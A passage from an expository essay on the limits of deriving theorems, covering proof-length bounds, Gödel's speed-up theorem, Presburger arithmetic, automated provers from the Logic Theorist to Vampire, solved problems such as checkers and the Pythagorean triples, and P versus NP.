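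There is a limit on how long a proof any theorem of n symbols needs, but nobody can compute it in general. The limit exists because there are only finitely many statements of n symbols, so some length is enough to prove every theorem among them. *Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (2014) connects this limit to the Busy Beaver function, which gives the longest time a halting program of a given length can run. A program that contains a statement S and searches for a proof of it is only slightly longer than S, and it halts if S is a theorem. The Busy Beaver number for programs of that length therefore limits how long a proof the program can find. But the Busy Beaver function is uncomputable, so this limit gives a searcher no practical stopping point.

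After an unsuccessful search for a proof of S, an AI therefore can't tell from the length of S whether it has searched far enough. This does not mean that any particular open problem needs a long proof. Pudlak would like to see a proof that some famous conjecture has no short proof in ZF, but in 1998 he called this a very distant goal. At the time, logicians could prove large lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements or for very weak proof systems.

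### How a new axiom can shorten a proof

The length of the shortest proof also depends on which axioms the reasoner may use. Consider this sentence, which refers to itself:

G: "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex symbols."

A googolplex is 10^(10^100). Suppose Peano arithmetic had such a short proof of G. Then G would be false, and Peano arithmetic could prove "not G" by displaying the short proof and checking it. It would then prove both G and its negation. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, G has no short proof and is therefore true.

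Peano arithmetic can nevertheless prove G, by checking every string of fewer than a googolplex symbols and verifying that none of them proves G. This proof is far too long for any computer to write down. But if we add the axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent", the argument in the previous paragraph becomes a proof of G that is short enough to store, even when fully formalised.

In 1936, Gödel announced a general theorem about proof length. It concerns a series of theories that starts with Peano arithmetic. The second theory can also reason about sets of numbers, the third about sets of those sets, and so on. As *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs* (Buss, 2021) restates the theorem, for any theory in the series and any computable function f, there are statements that both this theory and the next can prove, where the next theory has a proof of n steps but this one needs more than f(n).

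Gödel never published a proof. Other logicians proved the version that counts symbols. *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I* (Buss, 1994) contains the first publicly known proof of the version that counts steps. Buss showed that the stronger theory can prove every statement in a certain family within one fixed number of steps, while no fixed number is enough for the weaker theory.

The effect also occurs with sentences that don't refer to themselves. Harvey Friedman found an example about trees, which are branching diagrams without loops. For some n, every list of n trees in which the k-th has at most k + 10 vertices includes a tree that fits inside a later one. Peano arithmetic can prove this, but its shortest proof is longer than a tower of a thousand 2s, each the exponent of the one below. In a theory with axioms about sets of numbers, the proof is short.

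So the choice of axioms affects what a reasoner can reach in practice as well as what follows in principle. A reasoner that keeps to Peano arithmetic will never obtain Friedman's statement, although it follows from those axioms. Storing theorems as extra axioms does not produce such enormous savings in proof length, because adding a stored theorem's own proof to the start of any proof that uses it gives a proof from the original axioms that is longer by only a fixed amount. A large speed-up requires an axiom that the old ones do not imply, which the reasoner has to accept without proof.

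### Theories that a program can decide

Some theories avoid these limits because they express less. Presburger arithmetic describes the whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. It can express "every number is either even or odd", since an even number is y + y for some y. It cannot define prime numbers, because that requires multiplying one unknown number by another. The theory is consistent, complete and decidable, as *Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* (Rybalov, 2007) summarises. The listing program decides it, and proof length has a computable limit. Running the program until it has settled every statement of n symbols gives the limit for that length, which is the longest proof it needed.

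A decidable theory can still be impractical. Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, proved that for some constant c > 0 and every sufficiently large n, any decision procedure for Presburger arithmetic takes more than

2^(2^(cn))

steps on some sentence of n symbols. They did not need any unproved assumption. If c were one tenth, to take an invented value, and the bound already applied at 100 symbols, some sentence of that length would need more than 2^1024 steps, or about 10^308.

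Their bound also covers procedures that may guess and always guess right. *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic* (1998 reprint) states that it applies to the length of the shortest proofs too, for any complete set of axioms that a program can easily recognise. Even an AI with perfect mathematical intuition would therefore have to write out proofs of that length in the worst cases. For the real numbers with addition, the corresponding lower bound is 2^(cn). *proving that proving is hard* (2010) explains that the difficulty comes from combining operations on numbers with "for all" and "there exists", which allows short sentences to encode long computations.

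The difficulty of proving a theory decidable is a poor guide to how much computation it takes to decide. In a 1974 comparison of several theories, Meyer noted that Presburger arithmetic has a much simpler proof of decidability than the theory of the real numbers with addition and multiplication, yet is computationally harder. All these bounds concern the hardest sentence of each length, but programs that verify software routinely decide Presburger sentences that come up in practice.

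### Whether incompleteness makes the overhang small

The number of statements that the axioms leave unsettled does not limit the size of the overhang, because these independent statements lie outside the deductive closure and the overhang lies inside it. Even if there are infinitely many of them, a machine that reasons only from the axioms may still have plenty left to prove. For example, if we add a new property P to the language of any consistent theory, without adding any axioms about it, then "P holds of 0", "P holds of 1" and so on are all independent. This gives the theory infinitely many more independent statements without removing any of its theorems.

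Incompleteness would reduce the overhang people hope for if many of the open problems they care about turned out to be independent of ZFC. The continuum hypothesis, the first problem on Hilbert's 1900 list, is independent. For many problems about whole numbers, however, nobody has evidence of independence. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If it were false, a finite calculation with the counterexample would refute it, so if ZFC cannot settle it, it is true. Pudlak reported in 1998 that, for statements of this form, logicians studying weak theories of arithmetic could prove unprovability only when they had built the statement by Gödel's self-referential method. That may reflect the logicians' methods more than the problems, so it is only weak evidence that ordinary problems have proofs.

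The Busy Beaver results show more directly that provable facts can go unproved. ZF's axioms did not change between 2016 and 2026, yet over that time people found ever smaller machines that ZF cannot prove run forever. These limits of ZF were themselves provable before anyone proved them. Among six-state machines, BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) counted about 1,300 undecided ones in January, and by September BusyBeaverWiki reported a clear rise in solved machines, which it attributed in large part to AI solvers. ZF was already strong enough to settle the machines that were solved, though some of the remaining ones may be independent of it.

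An infinite closure does not make the overhang large either, because nearly everything in the closure can be worthless, as in the boiler example. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics*, Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman (2026) describe all statements provable from the axioms as an infinite network, of which human mathematics is a small part. They ask whether any purely formal condition could distinguish that part from the rest, and leave the question open.

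Gödel did not think undecidability ruled out replacing mathematicians with machines. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Buss quotes, he asked how fast the best possible program could decide whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A program can always decide this, because it has finitely many strings to check. If the running time grew only in proportion to n or n², Gödel thought a machine could take over all of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions, apart from choosing the axioms. Mathematicians would choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, further thought about the problem would be pointless.

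Gödel considered such a fast program entirely possible, but Buss argues against it. His first premise is that discovering mathematics is hard for people and machines, even when they work together. His second is that some of this difficulty lies in determining whether a statement has a proof of moderate length. If both are true, no program can answer such questions reliably and quickly. The first premise is a judgement about how hard mathematics is, and no theorem establishes it.

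## The cost of deriving everything

The program that lists every theorem reaches each proof in finite time, but that time can be far longer than the age of the universe. How long it takes depends on how many other statements the program has to produce first.

### How fast the list grows

Barkeshli and colleagues estimate the growth using the rule from the boiler example that joins any two statements with "and". Start with k statements. Joining them in all possible pairs gives a first layer of k² new statements. Joining the statements of the first layer in pairs gives (k²)² = k⁴, and the layer after that has k⁸. After j layers, the number is about

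k^(2^j)

Mathematicians call this doubly exponential growth, because the exponent itself grows exponentially.

The formula counts "A and B" separately from "B and A", and it also counts "A and A". A more careful program would join only different statements and use each pair once. Starting from ten statements, the two programs produce these numbers:

| Layer | All pairs | Each pair of different statements once |
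|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 45 |
| 2 | 10^4 | 990 |
| 3 | 10^8 | about 490,000 |
| 4 | 10^16 | about 10^11 |
| 5 | 10^32 | about 7 × 10^21 |
| 6 | 10^64 | about 3 × 10^43 |
| 7 | 10^128 | about 3 × 10^86 |
| 8 | 10^256 | about 5 × 10^172 |

By layer 7, the other program has produced more than 10^41 times as many statements as the careful one. The careful program still delays the explosion by only about one layer, because its eighth layer is larger than the other program's seventh.

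Part of the growth comes from the statements getting longer. Each line in layer 7 joins 128 of the original statements, counting repeats, and there are 10^128 ways to choose 128 items in order from ten. The number of statements is therefore doubly exponential in the number of layers but only exponential in their length. If a program works through statements in order of length, the number still grows exponentially, but more slowly per step than it does by layer.

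Nearly all of these lines are also repetitions. If order and repetition don't matter, ten statements have only 1,023 different conjunctions, one for each non-empty selection. Each of the 10^128 lines in layer 7 means the same as one of those, and anyone who accepts the ten statements would already accept all 1,023. Barkeshli and colleagues themselves call the example silly. It shows that deriving without selection takes an infeasible amount of computation, but not how many worthwhile theorems a more selective program would miss.

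The work of searching for a particular proof depends on the proof's length and on how many inferences the program could try at each step. Suppose there are always ten inferences to try, and the shortest proof has 20 steps. There are then 10^20 sequences of that length to try. Barkeshli and colleagues point out that treating a proved theorem as a single step makes proofs shorter, but also gives the program more options at each step. Suppose, again with invented figures, that storing ten theorems cuts the proof to ten steps. The program now has 20 options at each step, so there are 20^10, or about 10^13, sequences to try, which is ten million times fewer. But if it had to store 1,000 theorems to get the same shortening, there would be 1,010^10, or about 10^30, sequences, which is ten billion times more than with no stored theorems.

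### Physical limits

Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) estimates that the universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations in its history. The estimate uses the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a result in quantum mechanics that limits how fast any physical system can change from one distinguishable state to another. A system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Lloyd multiplied the density of matter in the universe by the volume from which light has had time to reach us, converted that mass to energy, and calculated how many operations the theorem allows for that energy in about ten billion years.

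This figure assumes that all the matter in that volume has been computing at full speed since the beginning, using all its energy. It also assumes the standard big-bang model and ignores factors smaller than about ten. Including gravitational energy, if it could be used for computing, would only double the figure. Lloyd also made a deliberately high estimate that all the computers people had built performed at most 10^31 operations in the two years before he wrote.

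If each statement in the table takes one operation, those computers could have finished layer 4 in two years, but not layer 5. The whole universe could have finished only two more layers, 5 and 6. Hardware a million times faster than that of 2001 would gain one layer.

In 1984, the philosopher Christopher Cherniak made a similar calculation for a more useful task, checking whether a set of beliefs is consistent. The textbook method is a truth table, which has one row for each way of assigning true or false to the basic propositions. With n independent propositions there are 2^n rows, and the beliefs are consistent if at least one row makes them all true. Cherniak imagined a machine that checks each row in the time light takes to cross a proton (about 3 × 10^−24 seconds) and runs for 20 billion years (about 6 × 10^17 seconds), then a common estimate of the age of the universe. The machine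 could check roughly 2 × 10^41 rows, but a table for just 138 propositions has about 3.5 × 10^41. People presumably have far more than 138 independent beliefs.

Cherniak's machine checks one row of the truth table at a time. Lloyd's limit of 10^120 operations covers the combined work of any number of machines running in parallel, but even at one operation per row, that is enough for only 398 propositions. Each extra proposition doubles the number of rows, so a machine a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more.

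These figures apply only to truth tables, and there are much better ways to check consistency. If two of the beliefs are "the pump has lost power" and "the pump has not lost power", comparing them shows that no row makes every belief true, however many other propositions there are. The general problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. Computer scientists call it satisfiability, or SAT. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* gives conference scheduling and circuit design as practical examples. No known method is fast on every SAT problem, as the next section explains, but programs now routinely solve many with thousands of propositions.

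### The British Museum procedure and the Logic Theorist

Programmers ran into this explosion almost as soon as they tried to prove theorems by computer. Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, name Allen Newell among the pioneers who tried it in the 1950s. Newell worked with Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon on the Logic Theorist, which was running by 1956. It was designed to prove theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program worked on an early chapter about "not", "or" and "if … then".

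The three also described the obvious alternative of starting from the axioms and generating everything that follows, shortest proofs first, until the desired theorem appears. They called this the British Museum algorithm because it seemed to them about as sensible as putting monkeys in front of typewriters to reproduce the books in the British Museum. It is a more orderly version of the listing program, since it writes down only valid proofs.

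The Logic Theorist worked backwards from the theorem it was trying to prove. To prove a statement B, it first looked for an axiom or earlier theorem that it could turn into B by substituting for the variables. If it found none, it looked for a known statement of the form "if A, then B" and tried to prove A. To prove "if A, then C", it could also look for a known "if A, then B" and try to prove "if B, then C". It compared crude features of two statements, such as how many variables they contained, before spending time on a detailed match.

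In the boiler example, such a program starts with the goal "the boiler will run dry". That is the conclusion of premise 3, so the next goal is "the tank is not filling". This is the conclusion of premise 2, so the next goal is "the pump has lost power", which is a premise. The program never writes a line about Lisbon, because that wouldn't help it reach the goal.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the chapter, and one of its proofs was shorter than the one Whitehead and Russell had printed. But it was not guaranteed to find a proof, because it could run out of goals to try. The British Museum algorithm would have proved the other 14 theorems too, given enough time.

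In 1960 the logician Hao Wang reported a program that proved all the theorems in the book's chapters on this kind of logic, more than 200 of them, in about three minutes of computing. It too worked backwards, but it always replaced a goal with smaller ones, so it was certain to stop with an answer. A systematic method that fitted the problem was more useful here than good guessing. Wang could guarantee an answer because this part of logic is decidable, unlike the larger first-order logic.

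### Discarding redundant consequences

Most modern provers for that larger logic descend from a rule called resolution, which John Alan Robinson published in 1965. The rule takes two statements, "C or L" and "D or not L", and derives "C or D". Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025), in *The Equational Theories Project*, describe how provers such as Vampire use rules of this type. The prover adds the *negation* of the desired theorem to the axioms, rewrites everything as a set of "or" statements, called clauses, and derives consequences until it reaches a contradiction. For the boiler, the clauses are:

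1. The pump has lost power.
2. The pump has not lost power, or the tank is not filling.
3. The tank is filling, or the boiler will run dry.
4. The boiler will not run dry. (This is the negated goal.)

Clauses 3 and 4 give "the tank is filling". Together with clause 2, this gives "the pump has not lost power", which contradicts clause 1. So the premises imply that the boiler will run dry.

Writing everything as clauses already stops the growth in the table. A clause contains no "and", so a prover stores "A and B" as two clauses, A and B. If ten statements are joined with "and" in every possible way, the prover still stores only the original ten.

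A saturation prover keeps a list of clauses to process. It removes one, derives everything that follows from it together with the clauses already processed, and adds the results to the list. If the list empties without a contradiction, the set is "saturated" and, provided the rules are complete, the theorem does not follow from the axioms. The prover also deletes clauses that cannot be needed. If it holds "the pump has lost power", it can delete "the pump has lost power or Lisbon is in Norway", because the shorter clause can replace the longer one in any proof. This is called subsumption. The prover also deletes clauses that are always true, such as "A or not A", and uses equations to simplify others. Once it has x + 0 = x, it replaces y + 0 with y everywhere.

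Equations need this treatment most. If terms can be added in any order and bracketed in any way, a sum of ten different terms can be written in 17,643,225,600 (18!/9!) equivalent ways. A prover that stores each version separately will fill its memory with versions of the same sum.

With suitable rules, a prover can delete redundant clauses and a proof will still exist if one existed before. But the remaining clauses can multiply without end, because each new clause may combine with every older one, and many of the results are new facts that no shorter fact replaces. In practice, provers therefore also discard clauses that are *not* redundant. Bolan and colleagues describe how Prover9, an older prover that still does well on algebra, gives each clause a weight based mainly on its length and discards those above a limit. Its waiting list holds 20,000 clauses by default, and once the list is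 full, the program discards most new ones. Either limit can make the prover discard a clause it needs to find a proof.

As a result, a prover's settings can make an enormous difference to how long a proof takes. In one case from the project, Prover9 took several hours to prove that a certain equation has a certain consequence. With better settings it took 0.2 seconds. Vampire failed on the same problem until its developers, after several attempts, adapted those settings for it, and then it took three seconds. Even the order of the axioms can decide whether a prover finds a proof at all. R, the statements a system can reach, is therefore very sensitive to choices that don't change the content of the axioms. Good settings are also much easier to find once somebody has found a proof, so discovering this one would have taken longer than 0.2 seconds.

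The best-known success of this approach is the Robbins conjecture. In the 1930s, the mathematician Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to imply all the laws of Boolean algebra, which is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that + can be done in any order and with any brackets. The third, in which n(x) plays the part of "not x", is

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

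Whether every Robbins algebra is a Boolean algebra was an open question for about sixty years, even though the equations that define a Robbins algebra fit on one line and a schoolchild could apply them. The logician Alfred Tarski and his students worked on it without settling it. In 1996 William McCune, at Argonne National Laboratory, ran a prover called EQP on the question for about eight days, and it found a proof that the answer is yes. EQP used about 30 megabytes of memory, and the proof fits on a page.

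EQP proved the conjecture without deriving everything. McCune built the rules about order and brackets into the program, so that it treated all the ways of writing a sum as one expression, and he had it discard equations above a set length. Steve Winker had already shown that the conjecture would follow if the three equations implied that some c and d satisfy n(c + d) = n(c), so EQP only had to derive that, which was easier than the original question. A 1996 workstation could find the proof, but only with Winker's theorem and McCune's choices. Bolan and colleagues give a similar example, a law with four operations that forces any system obeying it to have just one element. Every known proof of that came from a computer, though people have since rewritten one so that a human can follow it.

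### Checkers

Exhaustive work can finish when the domain is finite. Checkers, or draughts on an eight-by-eight board, has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues at the University of Alberta (2007) announced that they had solved the game, which is a draw with perfect play by both sides. They looked at only a tiny part of those positions.

They worked from both ends of a checkers game. They computed the result of every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten, and compressed the resulting 39 trillion positions into a 237-gigabyte database. They also searched forwards from the start of the game until each line of play reached a position in the database. Most lines get there soon because captures are compulsory, so pieces disappear quickly.

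The forward search was much smaller than it might have been because a proof that White can at least draw must cover every move Black could make, but needs only one good reply to each. Skipping the other replies roughly halves the exponent, reducing the search from b^d positions to about b^(d/2), where b is the number of moves available and d is the length of the game. There are about 300 ways to play the first three moves, and the group had to solve only 19 of them. They also started the search with a line of play that human experts considered best, so the program began with positions likely to matter.

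Even with the exponent halved, they estimated that searching forwards to the end would take about 10^21 positions. Storing the result of every position would have taken about 10^18 bytes. Combining the two methods cut the forward search to about 10^14 positions. Together, the search and the database covered roughly one in every four million positions in the game.

Work on solving checkers began in 1989 and used more than 200 processors at its peak in 1992. It stopped after 1996, when the database covered positions with up to eight pieces and the problem still looked too hard. When it resumed in 2001, the group could redo seven years of database work in a month. An average of 50 computers ran continuously during the last year. The resulting strategy never loses from the starting position, but it doesn't show how to win from every winnable position. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated that chess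 has between 10^40 and 10^50 positions, roughly the square of the number in checkers, and expected it to remain unsolved for a long time.

### The Pythagorean triples problem

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered a prize for settling whether all the whole numbers can be divided into two parts so that neither part contains all three numbers of a triple. Although the question covers infinitely many numbers, a finite check could show that no such division exists, because if the numbers from 1 to some n cannot be divided this way, neither can the full set.

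Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, proved that the numbers up to 7,824 can be divided into two sets with no Pythagorean triple in either, and that the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. There are 2^7825 ways to divide the latter, or about 10^2355, which is far more than Lloyd's 10^120. The proof took about four years of processor time, spread across 800 cores so that it finished in two days.

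They turned the question into a SAT problem. Each number gets a variable that is true if the number goes in the first part and false if it goes in the second. The triple 3, 4, 5 becomes two clauses, one requiring at least one of the three numbers to be in the first part and the other requiring at least one to be in the second. Numbers that belong to no triple drop out, which leaves 6,494 variables.

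Several further steps reduced the work:

- If a number occurs in only one triple, that triple can never cause trouble, because one can always put the number in whichever part breaks it up. Removing the triple may leave another number with only one, and so on. This brought the problem down to 3,745 variables.
- The two parts are interchangeable, so the researchers could place one number, 2520, in the first part without losing any possibilities.
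- One choice often forces others. With 3 and 4 in the first part, 5 has to go in the second. If 12 is there as well, 13 has to go in the first, because 5, 12 and 13 are also a triple.
- When a set of choices leads to a contradiction, the program records a new clause that rules out the combination responsible, so it doesn't repeat the same mistake elsewhere.

A truth table for 3,745 variables would still have about 10^1127 rows. Heule and colleagues divided the problem into a million cases, each fixing between 12 and 49 choices, and then divided those into billions of smaller cases. One program chose the divisions by testing which choices would constrain the rest of the problem most, and another solved the resulting cases. They estimated that the work would take 300,000 processor hours with the standard rule for choosing divisions. After they adjusted the rule by hand for this problem, the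 work took 35,000 hours, or about two minutes on average for each of the million cases.

The researchers also explained why the division first fails at 7,825. Once 2,520 is assigned to a part, every successful division of the numbers up to 7,824 puts 5,180 and 5,865 in one part and 625 and 7,800 in the other. But 5180² + 5865² and 625² + 7800² both equal 7825², so 7,825 cannot go in either part. This last step is easy to check, but proving that every successful division has this form requires the million cases, and nobody has found a short argument for it.

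The full proof took up almost 200 terabytes, and checking it took about 16,000 processor hours. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a later check with a formally verified program. Solving the problem again took 508 processor days, and the verified check took 2,608. Heule and colleagues wondered whether the same statement might be true for every larger number of parts, but with only proofs of this kind for each case. These proofs might grow so fast that the general statement could not be proved in ZFC.

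### Twenty-two million implications

The Equational Theories Project comes closest to deriving everything in a small area of mathematics. It concerns magmas, the simplest kind of algebra. A magma is any set with an operation ◇ that takes two elements and gives a third. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as x ◇ y = y ◇ x. There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. In September 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao and others set out to determine, for every pair, whether the first law implies the second, which makes 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. They finished on 14 April 2025, with every answer verified in Lean.

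Bolan and colleagues report that about 8.2 million of the implications are true, counting each law's trivial implication of itself, but that only 10,657 needed a direct proof. The rest follow because, if one law implies a second and the second implies a third, the first implies the third. Each implication also has a mirror image, in which the operation takes its inputs in the opposite order. Simple observations about the form of a law helped too. In the law x = y ◇ z, for instance, x does not appear on the right-hand side, so all elements are equal and the magma can have only one element. A total of 1,496 laws have this effect.

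The proofs themselves need only a modest amount of computing. Prover9 can derive all of a law's consequences on the list in at most one second, except for two laws and their mirror images, which take somewhat longer. The others would take under an hour and 20 minutes in total.

The 13.9 million false implications were harder. Listing proofs never shows that an implication is false, so somebody has to find a magma that obeys the first law and breaks the second. A single magma that obeys 1,000 of the laws and breaks the other 3,694 refutes 3.7 million implications at once. But the number of possible operations grows quickly with the size of the magma, from 16 on a set of two elements to 19,683 on three, about 4.3 billion on four and about 3 × 10^17 on five.

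The project could go beyond these sizes by first deriving some consequences of the law. For one difficult pair, the model finder Mace4 took two and a half minutes to rule out counterexamples with ten elements and had not finished size eleven after seven hours. When the participants added a fact that follows from the law in every finite magma, it finished size eleven in under five minutes. Adding another consequence cut that to less than a second. A third kind of addition, also true, made the search slower. The smallest counterexamples have 15 elements, but by the time the participants could find them this way, they had already constructed by hand one with 232 elements.

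A redundant consequence can be worth keeping, just as a stored theorem can, because the right one can cut a search from hours to a second.

About two dozen of the false implications needed constructions that worked for no others. The hardest took several months to refute, and several contributors wrote its Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long. Refuting these implications mainly took people's time. More computing of the same kind would not have replaced that work, because some of the counterexamples are infinite and can't be found by searching finite tables.

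The project also asked the same questions about finite magmas only. It settled nearly all of them but could not determine whether the law x = y ◇ (x ◇ ((y ◇ x) ◇ y)) implies x = ((x ◇ x) ◇ x) ◇ x in every finite magma. The participants suspect that it doesn't, but most of their methods for building counterexamples fail on it. The project's list of questions was finite, but each question concerns infinitely many magmas, whereas a checkers position has only finitely many continuations. Allowing one more use of the operation adds 57,882 laws, which form more than three billion pairs among themselves. For those laws, Bolan and colleagues report only partial progress on a single question, which of them force a magma to have just one element.

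## Whether any method can avoid exhaustive search

The checkers, Pythagorean and magma results each relied on shortcuts that people chose for that problem. In his letter to von Neumann, Gödel asked whether a single method could quickly decide if any given statement has a proof of at most n symbols. With an alphabet of 100 symbols and n = 1,000, trying every string takes about 10^2000 steps. Gödel thought the number of steps might grow only as n or n², which would mean a thousand or a million. He also asked how much one can improve on trial and error in other finite problems, such as testing whether a number is prime. Von Neumann was seriously ill with cancer, and no reply is known.

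### P, NP and SAT

By the early 1970s, computer scientists who did not know of the letter had made much the same question the central open problem of their field. A yes-or-no question is in the class P if some program always answers it in "polynomial time", meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n² or n⁵. A question is in the class NP, which contains P, if every "yes" has a reasonably short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. For SAT, the certificate is an assignment that makes the formula true, and for Gödel's question it is the proof. The P versus NP problem is whether every question in NP is also in P.

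Stephen Cook in 1971, and Leonid Levin independently in 1973, showed that SAT is as hard as anything in NP, so a fast program for SAT would give a fast program for every NP question. Problems with this property are "NP-complete". Gödel's question is also NP-complete, because it and SAT translate into each other:

- *Proofs into SAT.* Introduce variables for the symbol at each position of the proof, and more variables for each step of the program that checks it. Add clauses that require every step to follow from the one before and the last step to output "valid". Some assignment makes the whole formula true exactly when the statement has a proof of the given length.
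- *SAT into proofs.* Given a formula F, ask for a short proof of "some assignment makes F true". If such an assignment exists, writing it down and evaluating F is a short proof. If none exists, the statement is false, and sound axioms do not prove it.

A machine that only answers yes or no could still find proofs. We could ask it whether the statement has a proof of at most n symbols that begins with the first symbol of the alphabet, then try the second symbol, and so on until the answer is yes, and then do the same for each later position. With an alphabet of 100 symbols and a proof of length 1,000, this takes at most 100,000 questions. If P = NP and the power is small, we could therefore find a proof of any theorem that has one of manageable length, and nearly all the difficulty of mathematics would lie in knowing which statements to ask about.

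A polynomial-time method would still be impractical if the power were large. At n^100 steps, finding a proof of 1,000 symbols would take 10^300 steps. Levin also described a program that is fast if any fast method exists. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives the shorter ones more time, and checks whatever they print. Apart from the checking, it is slower than the best program only by a fixed factor, but if the best program is 1,000 bits long, that factor is about 2^1000, or 10^301. So even a proof that P = NP might not give anyone a usable prover. Most researchers expect that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved that either.

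### Theorems with no short proof

A fast search method would not help with a theorem whose shortest proof is too long to write down. The earlier results on Presburger arithmetic show that such theorems exist. Much simpler statements may have the same problem, such as the statement that a formula built from "and", "or" and "not" has no satisfying assignment. A truth table always proves such a statement, but it has 2^n rows for a formula with n variables.

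In 1979, Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow asked whether some better format gives every statement of this kind a proof of polynomial length. They allowed any format whose proofs a program can check in polynomial time. If no such format exists, then P ≠ NP, because if P = NP, the record of a fast SAT program's run would itself be a short proof. This suggested a research programme of looking for formulas that need long proofs in each format, from weak to strong. There are infinitely many formats, so researchers can't finish the job one at a time, but they hoped to find methods that would apply to all of them.

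In 1985, Armin Haken proved the first major lower bound on proof length for resolution, the rule that most automatic provers use. His formulas claim that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes, one to a hole. For 11 pigeons and ten holes, the formula has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and 561 clauses. Anyone can see by counting that the claim is false. Haken proved that a resolution proof of its falsity needs at least c^n clauses, for some constant c > 1 and every large enough n. His proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption, such as P ≠ NP. Most SAT solvers in effect build a resolution proof when they find that a formula has no solution, so they can't finish quickly on these formulas unless they have special rules for counting or symmetry.

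The difficulty disappears in a slightly richer format that, unlike resolution, can introduce new variables. Suppose that n + 1 pigeons do fit into n holes, one to a hole. If another pigeon sits in the last hole, it can move to the last pigeon's hole, and then the last pigeon and the last hole can be removed. That leaves n pigeons in n − 1 holes, and repeating the step eventually puts two pigeons in one hole, which is a contradiction. To write this argument down, a prover needs new variables for where the pigeons are after each move. Stephen Cook showed in 1976 that with these variables the proof has only polynomial length.

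Haken's bound therefore applies only to provers that can't make definitions, and it doesn't show that the pigeonhole principle is hard. When Pudlak surveyed the subject in 1998, nobody had a comparable bound for ordinary textbook logic, in which modus ponens applies to formulas of any form, and decades of later work did not produce one.

### How much lemmas shorten proofs

New definitions help because they let a prover state something general and reuse it. Lemmas do the same, and their effect is far larger in logic with "for all".

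Suppose a property I holds of 0, and whenever it holds of a number y, it holds of y + 1. Proving that I holds of 65,536 one number at a time takes 65,536 steps. A shorter proof uses J(x), which means "for every y, if I holds of y, it holds of y + 2^x". J(0) is the second premise. J(x) implies J(x + 1), because adding 2^x twice is the same as adding 2^(x+1). Sixteen steps therefore lead from J(0) to J(16). Since I holds of 0 and 2^16 = 65,536, J(16) implies that I holds of 65,536.

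J holds of 0 and passes from each number to the next, as I did, so the reasoner can repeat the trick. Let K(x) mean "for every y, if J holds of y, it holds of y + 2^x". Sixteen steps give K(16). K(16) gives J(65,536), which shows that I holds of 2^65,536, a number with 19,729 digits. Each further layer of lemmas adds another exponential and takes only a few more lines.

In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems whose proofs grow modestly when lemmas are allowed, but whose shortest lemma-free proofs grow like a tower of 2s, with one more 2 for each successive theorem. In a lemma-free proof, every formula is built from pieces of the theorem itself.

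This is consistent with the earlier point that storing a theorem as an axiom shortens proofs by only a fixed amount, because in Hilbert's format any line can already serve as a lemma. The longer proofs arise in search methods that work only with pieces of the goal, as Wang's program did. Such methods are attractive because they leave few choices at each step. A search that may introduce any lemma can reach the short proofs, but it has unlimited choices at each step.

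### Short proofs that are hard to find

A fair test compares a prover's running time with the length of the shortest proof. A prover can then take exponential time on Haken's formulas without counting as slow, because every resolution proof of them is exponentially long. A proof format is "automatable" if some program always finds a proof in time polynomial in the length of the formula plus the length of its shortest proof.

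In *Automating Resolution Is NP-Hard* (2019), Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP. They showed how to turn any formula F into a formula G that encodes, roughly, the claim that F has a short resolution refutation, meaning a derivation of a contradiction from F. If some assignment satisfies F, it also satisfies everything that resolution derives from F, so no derivation can reach a contradiction. Following the assignment through the supposed refutation line by line gives a short proof that G is false. If no assignment satisfies F, every resolution proof that G is false is enormously long, or there is none because G is true. A program that quickly found short resolution proofs could therefore be used to determine whether F is satisfiable, which would solve SAT.

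The result also covers programs that may return a proof somewhat longer than the shortest. So if P ≠ NP, some statements follow from their premises by a short chain of steps that all use one of the simplest rules in logic, but no program can reliably find such chains in a reasonable time. Atserias and Müller proved this for a weaker proof format than the ones mathematicians use. For a format as flexible as ordinary mathematics, the translation between SAT and proofs gives the same conclusion directly.

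### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

P ≠ NP would mean that SAT takes more than polynomial time, but it could still take far less than 2^n steps. Much of the research on the range between those bounds concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each clause joins at most three variables or negated variables. It is still NP-complete.

Programs have long solved 3-SAT faster than by trying every assignment. *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (John D. Cook, 2026) describes a 1985 algorithm by Monien and Speckenmeyer that takes about 1.618^n steps for n variables, times the length of the formula. For 100 variables, 1.618^n is about 8 × 10^20, while there are about 10^30 possible assignments. The running time is still exponential, since 1.618^n equals 2^(0.694n). Later algorithms lowered the 0.694, which raised the question of whether it could be lowered to zero.

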